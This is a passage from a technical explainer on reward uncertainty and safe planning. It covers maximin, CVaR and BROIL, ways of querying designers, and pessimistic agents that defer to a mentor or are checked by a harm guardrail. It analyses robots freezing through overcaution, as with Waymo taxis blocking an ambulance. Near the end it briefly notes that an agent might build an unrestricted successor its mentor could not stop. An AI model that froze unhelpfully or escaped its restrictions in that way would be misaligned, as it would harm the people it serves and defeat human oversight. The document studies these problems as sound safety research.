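All of this assumes the default is safe. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) warn that planning only for unlikely events can make an agent absurdly cautious, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed that a cautious default can cause trouble. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), about a third of the city lost power and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that the workers were slow to reply, and taxis sat at junctions with their hazard lights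 on. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. One taxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

These taxis were following a rule to stop when unsure, which doesn't require a set of candidate reward functions. But a robot that stops in the middle of a junction blocks the road whichever rule made it stop.

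Making the default the reference point can hide this kind of harm. Suppose one candidate penalises blocking traffic, and scores waiting on the ramp at −50 and merging at 0. Another scores waiting at 0 and merging at −1. If maximin uses these scores directly, the car merges, because merging's worst score is −1 and waiting's is −50. If the designer measures scores relative to waiting, waiting scores 0 under both candidates, while merging scores +50 under the first and −1 under the second, so the car waits. The harm of waiting has become a gain from merging, and that gain has no effect on the maximin choice because merging scores a loss under the other candidate.

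### Averaging over the worst cases

Softer rules take the candidates' probabilities into account, so that an unlikely candidate can't always block a plan by itself. Two of them come from finance. The value at risk (VaR) of a plan at level α is the highest score that the plan reaches or exceeds with probability at least α:

VaR = the largest x for which P(J(π, R) ≥ x) ≥ α

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score over the worst 1 − α of cases. Suppose the lava weight is −20 with probability 0.05, 0 with probability 0.90 and +20 with probability 0.05.

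| Rule | Short route | Long route | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| VaR, α = 0.9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Lowest score | −13 | 2 | 0 |

For the short route, the worst 10% of cases consists of 5% with a score of −13 and 5% with a score of 7, so the average is −3. The worst 20% consists of the same 5% with −13 and 15% with 7, so the average is 2, the same as for the long route. If the robot averages over any larger fraction, it crosses the lava. Without the long route, it stops freezing once the fraction is above about 14%.

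The value at risk is 7 because the short route scores at least 7 with probability 0.95. It would still be 7 if the worst lava weight were −20 million, so this rule doesn't protect against a disaster that is rare enough.

Value at risk is also much harder to optimise. Brown and colleagues cite a proof by Delage and Mannor that the problem is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. Part of the difficulty is that the planner has to decide which candidates to ignore. If it can ignore ten of 100 equally likely candidates, it has about 17 trillion combinations to choose from.

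Mixing two good plans can also produce a bad one. Suppose plan P scores −100 under one candidate and 10 under all the others, while plan Q scores −100 under a different candidate and 10 under the rest. Each of these two candidates has a probability of 6%. At α = 0.9, value at risk ignores the worst 10% of cases, so it is 10 for each plan. Tossing a coin to choose between the plans scores −45 on average under either candidate. Together the two candidates have a probability of 12%, so the coin toss has a value at risk of −45. A planner therefore can't count on finding the best policy through small improvements.

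CVaR doesn't have this problem. The average over the worst 10% of cases is −56 for each plan and −45 for the coin toss, and in general a mixture's CVaR is never below the average for the plans in it. Brown and colleagues use an equivalent formula for CVaR:

CVaR = max over σ of [σ − (1 / (1 − α)) Σᵢ pᵢ max(0, σ − J(π, Rᵢ))]

Here σ is a threshold, and the sum is the average amount by which the scores fall short of it. For the short route at α = 0.9, the best threshold is 7. Only the −20 candidate falls short, by 20 points with probability 0.05, so the formula gives 7 − 10 × 0.05 × 20 = −3.

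To turn this into a linear program over occupancies, the planner gives each candidate a variable zᵢ for its shortfall:

maximise σ − (1 / (1 − α)) Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ, subject to

- zᵢ ≥ σ − Σ μ(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) and zᵢ ≥ 0 for each candidate i
- the same flow equations and non-negativity conditions as for maximin

The planner doesn't have to choose which candidates to count, because zᵢ is 0 for every candidate that reaches the threshold.

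CVaR still needs a reference point, because adding 20 points to every plan's score under the −20 candidate would raise the short route's CVaR to 7. CVaR also doesn't always prevent freezing. If the only two candidates are a reward and its negative, and they are equally likely, every plan has a mean score of 0. The average over a plan's worst cases can't be higher than its mean, so no plan beats a default that scores 0. A softer rule makes the robot act only if the probabilities favour some action.

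### Mixing the mean and the worst cases

Brown and colleagues' method, Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (BROIL), maximises a weighted average of the mean and CVaR:

λ E[J(π, R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR[J(π, R)]

At λ = 1, the agent plans for the mean reward, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. If those are the worst 10%, the lava probabilities above give the short route a score of 7λ − 3(1 − λ), or 10λ − 3. The robot therefore crosses the lava if λ is above 0.5, or above 0.3 if its only alternative is staying put.

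The designer can choose λ to suit the task. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that encounters an unfamiliar object in the road with a vacuum cleaner that encounters an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should treat the object as a hazard, while the vacuum cleaner faces much less risk.

Another version of BROIL replaces J(π, R) with the agent's advantage over a human demonstrator, J(π, R) − J(π_E, R), which Brown and colleagues call baseline regret. Minimax regret instead compares the agent with the best plan for each candidate reward function.

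They first tested BROIL on a factory problem. A machine passes through four stages of ageing, and at each stage the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, especially when the machine is old. The agent planned with 2,000 sampled rewards and computed CVaR over the worst 1% of cases. At λ = 1 it never replaced anything. At λ = 0 it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. Accepting a slightly lower average reward greatly improved the worst cases.

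Here caution made the agent do more. The penalty for doing nothing varied between candidate reward functions, like any other penalty, and no default option was guaranteed to score 0.

The second test used a grid of red and white cells with unknown penalties. The agent saw one demonstration, which kept to white cells and covered only part of the grid. At λ = 0, the baseline-regret version avoided red cells completely, and it took more shortcuts through them as λ increased. The plain-score version took a shortcut through a red cell even at λ = 0, because some candidates also penalized white cells heavily, so a long detour would score badly under them. The cautious route therefore depended on the reference point.

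Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with a linear-programming version of Syed and Schapire's worst-case method that allowed each feature's weight to be positive or negative. An agent using this method also avoided red cells, but the method's emphasis on matching the demonstrator's average features made the agent move partly at random, and it didn't always finish quickly. BROIL had a better mean and CVaR than both this method and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. But Brown and colleagues calculated the mean and CVaR across the same kind of sampled rewards that BROIL had used for planning, so BROIL was likely to do better.

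The linear program is fast enough for moderately large problems. For a grid with 3,600 states, it took about two minutes on a laptop. That time doesn't include inferring the distribution over rewards, which usually requires solving many planning problems. Brown and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee safety.

### Larger problems

Javed and colleagues extended BROIL to problems with continuous movement, where the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities and a linear program isn't practical. Their method, PG-BROIL, improves a policy in small steps. In each step, the agent tries out its current policy, scores the results under every candidate, and finds the threshold σ. It then adjusts the policy, giving extra weight to candidates that score at or below σ. When λ = 0.5 and the risk measure covers the worst 10% of cases, each of these candidates counts 11 times as much as an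 equally likely candidate above σ.

In one test, a simulated robot could reach its goal faster by crossing a grey region of uncertain value. The region was worth 40 or 50 with a combined probability of 70%, 0 with probability 20%, and −40 or −500 with probability 5% each. Its value averages +5 overall but −270 over the worst 10% of cases. At high values of λ, the robot drove straight through it. At λ = 0.45 the robot avoided part of the region, and at low values it avoided nearly all of it.

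Training became unstable when λ was close to 0. At λ = 0 the objective was CVaR alone, but the resulting policy had both a lower CVaR and a lower mean than the policy for λ = 0.2.

Javed and colleagues also tested learning from people's preferences between demonstrations. In one task, a robot had to collect rubbish without entering a grey border area. In another, a robot arm had to reach a target without passing through a region that the demonstrations never entered. The table compares PG-BROIL with Bayesian REX, which infers a distribution over rewards in the same way but plans for the mean reward.

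| Task | Measure | Planning for the mean | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish | Pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Rubbish | Steps in the border area | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Robot arm | Steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Robot arm | Steps in the uncertain region | 13.5 | 1.7 |

This comparison isolates the effect of the planning rule, which the main Lavaland experiment couldn't do. In the rubbish task, caution also prevented idleness. The mean reward gave about as much weight to being in the white area as to picking up rubbish, so the robot had little reason to do more than stay there. Many candidates gave the white area a negative weight, so the robot had to collect rubbish to score well under them.

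The size of the advantage is less certain. For the rubbish task, Javed and colleagues reported the best of several values of λ, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which value would do best. The results for the robot arm come from only three training runs and varied a lot, so the small difference at the target means little.

The 2026 method that maximises the mean minus two standard deviations also uses probabilities. But like the variance penalty for ensembles, it can reject a plan because one candidate scores it much higher than the others do. CVaR never rejects a plan for this reason, because raising a plan's score under one candidate can't lower the average over its worst cases.

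### When the unlikely candidate is right

A softer rule can still lead the robot to cross the lava. If the rule averages over the worst 25% of cases, the short route scores 3 and the long route scores 2, so the robot crosses. If the true weight is −20, the robot scores −13 on this trip and on every later one.

CVaR still depends on the size of the possible loss. If the worst lava weight were −2,000 instead of −20, the short route's average over the worst 25% of cases would be −393, and the robot would go round. But a very low probability can cancel out a very large loss. If the bad candidate has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the robot crosses unless it would lose more than 12,500 points to lava. A sample of 2,000 candidates also has an 82% chance of leaving out the bad one, in which case maximin wouldn't account for it either.

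The probabilities are the weakest part of this calculation. Alice's proxy gives no evidence about lava, so they come entirely from the prior. If whoever wrote the prior overlooked lava, as Alice did when she wrote her reward, they may have given the correct candidate a low probability.

A designer could keep some of maximin's protection by adding a minimum score to the linear program:

Σ μ(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) ≥ −10 for each candidate i

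This would rule out the short route, whose lowest score is −13, however unlikely the −20 candidate is. It would still allow the trip past eight unfamiliar objects, which can lose at most 1 point. But the right minimum depends on how much a point is worth under each candidate, which can't be determined from Alice's proxy either.

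## Asking the designer which candidate is right

Alice left lava out of her reward because she didn't think of it, but she could easily judge it if the robot asked. In the three-route example, the robot might ask whether a step on lava is worse than a step on dirt. If she says no, the −20 candidate drops out, the short route's lowest score rises from −13 to 7, and a maximin robot takes it instead of the long route, which scores 2. If she says yes, only the −20 candidate remains, and the robot can take the long route without the risk of missing a large reward on the lava.

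Once the robot knows that the lava weight is below −5, where the long route becomes the better one, it has no use for the exact figure. (Comparing lava with dirt works only because there are three candidates. If −3 were also possible, the robot should ask whether Alice would accept five extra steps on dirt to avoid one on lava.)

A strict maximin robot wouldn't give up even a fraction of a point to ask, because the long route already guarantees 2 and no answer can improve on that if the true weight is −20. A robot using minimax regret has a reason to ask. Its regret could be as high as 15 if it commits to a route without an answer, but a correct answer reduces that to 0.

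Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish learning the reward from learning what to do. Their robot picks a starting state, and a person demonstrates what she would do from there. The robot can pick the state that should reveal most about the reward, or the one that should reveal most about where its current policy goes wrong. Under the second rule, it doesn't request demonstrations just to learn the exact penalty in places it already avoids. In a 10 by 10 grid with only two possible starting cells, a version of the second rule that also counted how often the robot visits each state reached zero regret within 50 demonstrations, well ahead of the reward-learning rule. In a smaller grid where the robot could start anywhere, both kinds of rule did about equally well, presumably because almost any cell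 could matter.

### Yes-or-no questions about a single reward

Regan and Boutilier use bound queries, which ask whether the reward for an action in a given state is at least b. The robot sets b halfway between the current limits on that reward, so either answer halves the range. Because people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, the robot can rephrase the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

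For each state and action, the robot multiplies the width of the reward interval by how often a policy visits that pair, then asks about the pair with the largest product. It considers visits under both its own minimax-regret policy and the rival policy that gives it the most regret. Suppose the lava weight can be anywhere from −20 to +20. The robot first asks Alice whether lava is worth at least 0 and, if she says no, whether it is worth at least −10. If she says no again, the robot goes around the lava.

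In the maximin version of this method, the robot counts only the visits of its own policy, not those of the rival policy. On the three-route map, the robot's policy avoids lava, so the robot would never ask about lava.

In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the regret-based method found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average, and after fewer than 100 it could prove that its policy was optimal. By then the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width. Always asking about the widest interval cut this to 15.6%, but reduced regret more slowly. In the problem of dividing computing resources between servers, regret was almost zero after 200 questions. The questions covered 12% of the 900 state-action pairs, compared with 68% when maximin was used to choose them.

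### Choosing between imperfect rewards

Alice may find it easier to compare whole reward functions by the behaviour they produce. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) have the designer pick the best proxy from a small set, then use inverse reward design to update the candidates' probabilities. The normalising constant takes much less computation than before because it covers only the proxies in that set.

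In one example, Alice wants an assistant to book cheap flights without layovers, but forgets to mention that she dislikes flying overnight. Her reward still selects the best training flight, because that flight is non-stop. The assistant then offers her a choice between two deliberately poor rewards that both ignore layovers. One would book a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which reveals the dislike of overnight flights that her own reward left out.

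A designer can provide far more information by comparing poor options with each other than by only picking the best one. With ten proxies, picking the best has ten possible outcomes, but comparing them in pairs can reveal any of about 3.6 million rankings.

Mindermann and colleagues choose the set with the highest expected information gain:

H(answer) − Σᵢ pᵢ H(answer | Rᵢ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what Alice will say, and the second subtracts the part due to her inconsistency. This rule does not account for whether an answer could change the plan. If Alice always answers correctly, the question about lava and dirt gives 0.92 bits of information when the three lava weights are equally likely. A question about grass that splits the candidates evenly gives 1 bit, so the robot would ask it first even on a map without grass.

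*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports that, in simulation, choosing questions by information gain alone did worse than choosing them at random on the easiest comparisons, where one option was much better than the other. A rule that also targeted the boundary between preferred and rejected outcomes did better than random.

Mindermann and colleagues tested their method on flight bookings and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five questions, small random sets of proxies gave better results in new environments than inverse reward design with the full set. Choosing the sets by information gain improved results further. Letting the designer adjust a single weight while the others stayed fixed also worked. However, the designers were simulated, and the robot planned for the mean reward.

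Like the original inverse reward design, the method can't reveal the value of lava if the training environment has no lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) therefore has the robot keep asking questions after deployment. The robot collects the environments it encounters into batches and chooses one set of proxies for the whole batch. A person picks the best proxy for each environment, and the updated probabilities carry over to the next batch. Meanwhile, the robot plans cautiously, using either the lowest sampled reward at each step or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

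In tests on 12 by 12 grids, the robot identified the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. With a single training environment, it came close to optimal behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. When each batch introduced new features, it needed about 40 answers. But the robot's list included these features from the start, with their values set to zero until they appeared, so the test doesn't show that a robot can learn about something it can't represent.

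While the cautious robot was still unsure of the reward, it earned much less than one that planned for the mean reward, and it tended to stay near its starting point. Its losses fell sharply at about the time the other robot's behaviour became optimal. The designer's answers got the cautious robot moving without any change to its planning rule.

### Asking permission to change things

Sometimes the robot only needs to know whether it may change something. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into those the robot may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The robot treats an unknown feature as forbidden until it has permission to change it. The planner enforces this by requiring zero occupancy for every state in which such a feature has changed.

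In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch across an office. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and the alternatives involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot works out its best plan for different combinations of permissions and only considers asking about features that at least one of these plans would change, so it would not ask about a box in a corner that no efficient route goes near.

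The robot may then ask one question covering up to k features. It chooses the features that minimize its largest possible regret compared with asking about any other k. In a variation on the office example, the robot can also ask whether it may open the door if it closes the door afterwards. When the question can cover two features, a simpler greedy method asks only about the door. The minimax-regret method asks about the door and the carpet, because closing the door takes only one extra step and permission to cross the carpet is worth more.

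Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,500 layouts of a 6 by 6 grid with ten carpets. Their method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, with less computation. Its advantage over the greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. Every layout had a route without carpets, so a badly chosen question could slow the robot down but couldn't make it unsafe.

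*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses cases where the robot has no safe plan yet. The aim is to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. Suppose two plans both require opening the same door, but one then dirties a carpet and the other moves a box. Opening the door has a 50% chance of being allowed, and dirtying the carpet and moving the box each have a 60% chance. Asking about the actions in order of how likely they are to be allowed takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the door first takes only 1.7, because a refusal rules out both plans.

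### Different kinds of feedback

A yes-or-no answer takes little effort, but a demonstration may teach the robot more. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let the robot choose which states to ask about and what kind of feedback to request. It can ask a person to approve an action, rank two actions, correct its driving or demonstrate a safe action. It asks more often about the kinds of state where earlier feedback contradicted its predictions. Its choice of format also depends on the effort required and the chance of getting a reply.

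In four simulated tasks, this robot caused about the same harm as the best alternative method, or less, but avoiding harm took longer. In a task with breakable vases, its average trip cost was 63, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored the vases and 54 for one that knew all the penalties. Corrections were especially effective, but they require someone to watch the robot constantly.

This robot starts by assuming all its actions are harmless, so feedback adds restrictions instead of removing them. That is a poor starting point for a robot that may come across lava, because it could drive in before asking.

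Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a person's demonstrations to identify features that the person didn't control carefully. The robot's starting beliefs keep what it learned about well-taught features and drop what it learned about poorly taught ones. It then asks the person to compare trajectories that differ in the poorly taught features, and explains which feature to focus on. In simulation, this approach without the explanations scored 13% higher on average than standard preference learning after five questions, and 30.8% higher in the best case. In a study with 12 people teaching a robot arm to carry a mug, both the revised starting beliefs and the explanations improved the learned reward.

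The explanations can make performance worse after many questions. In the simulations with one poorly taught feature, performance rose and then fell, because answers about that feature alone don't show how to weigh it against the others. In a further step, a language model judges which features are irrelevant to the task, and the robot assumes that their weights are close to zero. This would be risky for a cautious robot, because if the model judged lava irrelevant, the robot would all but discard the −20 candidate without asking Alice.

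### How many questions, and how reliable the answers

A robot with a separate unknown reward for every state and action has many rewards to ask about. If the reward is linear in features, the robot has fewer questions to ask, because one answer about lava applies to every lava tile. Choosing the questions can still take a lot of computation, since there are 91,390 ways to pick four features to ask about from 40 relevant ones.

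Bajgar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average number of demonstrations their method needs, but it is far too high to be useful in practice. For a grid with 100 cells and four moves, a discount factor of 0.9 and a demonstrator with β = 4, the limit is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations for 90% confidence that the policy is within 0.1 of the best. In their test on a grid of that size, the robot met this standard after about 50 demonstrations.

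The answers may also be wrong. If Alice misunderstands a bound query and says that lava is worth at least 0, the robot permanently rules out −20 and drives into the lava. Regan and Boutilier leave such errors to future work. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that every answer is accurate.

A robot that allows for mistakes has the opposite problem, because no answer rules out a candidate. Suppose the three lava weights start out equally likely and Alice's answers are right 90% of the time. If she says that lava isn't worse than dirt, the −20 candidate still has a probability of about 5%, and under strict maximin it can still block the short route. Conditional value at risk lets evidence from repeated answers add up. If the robot averages over the worst 10% of cases, the short route scores about −3.5 after one such answer and 5.8 after two, so the robot crosses the lava after the second answer.

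Asking Alice a second time doesn't help if she repeats her mistake, for instance because she doesn't know that lava will destroy the robot. Showing her the consequences would help, but the robot can't safely demonstrate a drive into lava. Merker and colleagues used simulated trajectories for this reason. They also warn that if a filter hides unsafe behaviour, reward models trained on the remaining examples tend to overrate behaviour that people would reject. Liampas points out that people may struggle to judge a reward function from its weights, and suggests showing them the resulting routes with the differences highlighted.

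The robot and the person also need a shared vocabulary for these questions. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot already has the right features and that the person understands them. If the robot describes terrain only by its colour values, it could ask Alice how she feels about red, but her answer might have nothing to do with lava.

### When the answer comes too late

Some decisions can't wait for a reply, as Waymo's taxis showed during the San Francisco power cut. Asking in advance would avoid some delays, but only in situations the robot or its designer can foresee.

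For urgent decisions, the robot could fall back on an extra reward that it can calculate without asking anyone. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) rewards an agent for remaining able to reach possible future goals. The method compares the agent with a default, such as doing nothing, so that the agent has no incentive to preserve options that would have disappeared anyway. If driving into lava would destroy the robot, it would lose access to every future goal, so it has a reason to go round even if its original reward ignores lava. The method offers much less protection against harm that is easy to reverse, such as startling Alice, and someone still has to choose a suitable default.

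## Guarantees against unforeseen harm when the true hypothesis is in the set

A robot that can't wait for an answer could hand control to someone who knows what to do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines this idea with worst-case planning. A mentor, either a person or a policy that people already trust, chooses the action whenever the agent asks. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a disaster, even one that nobody thought to describe.

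### How the pessimistic agent chooses

The agent's hypotheses are world-models instead of candidate reward functions. A world-model gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, based on the history so far and the agent's next action, so uncertainty about the reward is part of uncertainty about the world. Unlike Alice's robot, this agent sees a reward after every action. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the models share a scale and a zero, and the agent needs no separate reference point.

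At each step, the agent updates the models' probabilities with Bayes' rule. It then takes the models in order, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a cut-off β. From these it chooses the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over ν in the set of V(π, ν)

V(π, ν) is the discounted future reward that policy π can expect in world-model ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

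Suppose there are four models, and the agent can take a new route or a familiar one.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Value of the new route | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Value of the familiar route | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At β = 0.85, the first two models are enough, because their total is 0.9. The new route's lowest value among them is 0.8, so the agent takes it. At β = 0.95, the agent also needs the third model, which brings the total to 0.98. The new route's lowest value drops to 0.1, so the agent takes the familiar route. The fourth model can block a plan only if β is at least 0.98.

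Like value at risk, this kind of cut-off ignores how bad outcomes are in the models it excludes, so a disaster that is improbable enough has no effect on the plan.

### When the mentor takes over

The agent also keeps a set of possible mentor policies, which it updates whenever it sees the mentor act. To decide whether to defer, it samples one world-model and one mentor policy according to their current probabilities. It calculates the value that policy would achieve in that world-model, and defers if this exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the sampled policy would get 0.7, the agent's worst case is 0.5, and the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 10%.

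The agent also defers whenever its best worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter assume that every reward the agent actually receives is at least some small positive amount, so it never sees a reward of 0, though it still considers one possible.

### Three theorems

Let μ be the true world-model, π_β the agent's pessimistic policy and π_m the mentor's policy. If μ and π_m both start with positive prior probability, then with probability 1

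lim inf [V(π_β, μ) − V(π_m, μ)] ≥ 0

In the long run, the agent's policy is at least as good as the mentor's. The proof is by contradiction. If the mentor's policy kept beating the agent's by some fixed margin, the agent would keep drawing models that show this advantage, keep deferring, and keep seeing what the mentor's actions lead to. Models that predict those results wrongly would lose their probability, so the models left in the set would come to give similar values for the mentor's policy, and its worst-case value would be high. But the agent always picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, so its own policy couldn't be much worse.

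The second theorem follows from the first. The chance of deferring goes to 0, because sampled mentors eventually stop offering a noticeable improvement. Deferrals caused by a worst case of 0 also stop after a finite number of steps, since the agent's positive rewards are evidence against the models that predict zero.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that a program could detect from the history of actions, observations and rewards, within limits on time and memory that the designer sets. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

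1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true model, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event.

The proof uses μ_E, an imaginary double of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, no evidence can favour one model over the other, so the double's probability stays at c_E times the true model's. The true model's probability could fall through bad luck, but it has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its prior. If β is close enough to 1, the double therefore almost certainly stays in the set throughout. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or defers.

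The product c_E w(μ) is the prior probability of the double. If the true model has a prior of 1 in 100 and the double is a thousand times less likely, limiting the risk to 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first. If this period raised the true model's probability to one half, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

In Alice's case, E could be driving onto lava. Nobody has to list this event in advance, because the agent's models include a double for every event in the class. The guarantee also doesn't depend on the reward signal being right about lava, because the imagined zero reward keeps the agent away.

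### What deferring solves and what it leaves open

Deferring to the mentor lets the agent avoid freezing. On the map without a detour, the robot could find that crossing the lava and staying put both have a worst case of 0. It would then call the mentor. If the mentor crosses and the rewards stay positive, that outcome refutes the models in which lava ends all reward, and the robot may cross by itself next time.

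The mentor has to know a safe action but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. This is less demanding than asking a supervisor to veto bad actions, because people can avoid a disaster out of habit without being able to spot the steps that lead to it. But the mentor has to respond in time, which Waymo's remote workers couldn't always do.

The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time, however close β is to 1. Cohen and Hutter tentatively suggest that a 99% pessimistic agent could often outperform people, because people overlook many patterns they could be 99% sure of from their own observations.

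Nobody could run this agent on a realistic problem, since it has to rank an enormous set of world-models and plan for the worst of them at every step. The theorems also don't establish how long the agent takes to match its mentor. With β at 0.9999999, it might need the mentor's help for a very long time.

The safety theorem also covers only the first time an event happens. Suppose the mentor drives across lava, damages the robot, and the reward signal doesn't register the damage. This refutes the double for lava, so the theorem no longer rules out the robot doing the same thing every day. The theorem also doesn't cover harms that take more computation to detect than the designer's limits allow.

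The performance theorem alone does not rule out irreversible harm. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. They point out that results like Cohen and Hutter's compare the agent with the mentor from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent already in Hell, or a robot that has already melted in lava, passes this test because the mentor couldn't do any better from there. The safety theorem has to rule out such cases.

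### Asking for help without a prior

Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state. Their agent asks for help when its state is too different from those it has seen, and it assumes what it learned in one state applies to similar ones. It needs no prior over world-models. Both its total shortfall from the mentor and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the per-step average of each goes to 0.

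Progress can be extremely slow, however. If a state has n dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the bound on the average shortfall therefore takes about 16 times as many steps with one dimension, and about four million times as many with ten. The agent also needs a good measure of how similar states are. If lava looks much like red clay to its sensors, it may fail to ask for help when it should.

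Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes weren't catastrophic.

### A simpler pessimist

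*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) revises the pessimistic agent that Cohen had worked on six years earlier. It drops the worst-case rule and has the agent maximise its average reward over all its world-models. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore believes that trying something new could lower its rewards far more than it could raise them.

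The averaging robot in Alice's example crossed the lava because a possible +20 offset a possible −20. Here the best possible reward is 1, so no possible reward can offset −L. If the agent gives probability p to getting −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value is −1 or lower. With L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of getting −L forever is enough for it to hand over control.

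The agent also lets a randomly chosen mentor take over at random times, less and less often, to learn from what the mentors do. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps in the first T at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 steps in the first million. The 2020 agent had no such rate. But the new comparison also starts from wherever the agent has ended up, so it doesn't count earlier irreversible mistakes.

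The safety result covers any event E that a program can detect. If K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest such program and C is a constant, the agent never causes E before a mentor does, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required L. A larger L makes the agent call for help more often. With L = 1,000, a discount factor of 0.9 and a prior of 1 in 100 on the true model, the bound on the expected number of safety handovers is about 46,000, and it doubles when L doubles. A very large L also protects against the second or third occurrence of a simple event, so a single accident by a mentor doesn't end the protection.

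Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run their agent exactly. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it leaves both to its mentors. If success requires something no mentor can do, the agent can't do it either. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who later took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### A bound on the probability of harm

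Another approach checks each action before the agent takes it and leaves the agent's goals unchanged. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a guardrail that rejects an action if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Different theories of the world give different estimates, and nobody knows which theory is true, so the guardrail uses the highest estimate given by any theory that is still plausible.

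Suppose four theories have the same probabilities as the world-models above, and the guardrail rejects actions with more than a 20% chance of harm.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Theory 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Chance of harm | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is 9.4%, so a guardrail that averages over the theories allows the action.

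The simplest bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Under that assumption, the posterior probability of the true theory goes to 1 if its prior probability is positive. Bengio and colleagues pick the theory with the largest product of its probability and the chance of harm under it. They prove that after enough observations, the chance of harm under this theory is at least as high as the true chance. Here they would pick theory 3, with 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04, so the guardrail would use its 50% chance of harm and reject the action. But they don't show how many observations are enough, and the observations aren't independent if the agent changes its behaviour as it learns.

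Without independence, the true theory may never win out. But as in Cohen and Hutter's proof, its probability is unlikely to fall far below its prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, it always stays at or above δ times the prior. Bengio and colleagues use this to define a set of plausible theories. They rank the theories by probability and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If P* is the true theory's prior probability and

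α < δP*

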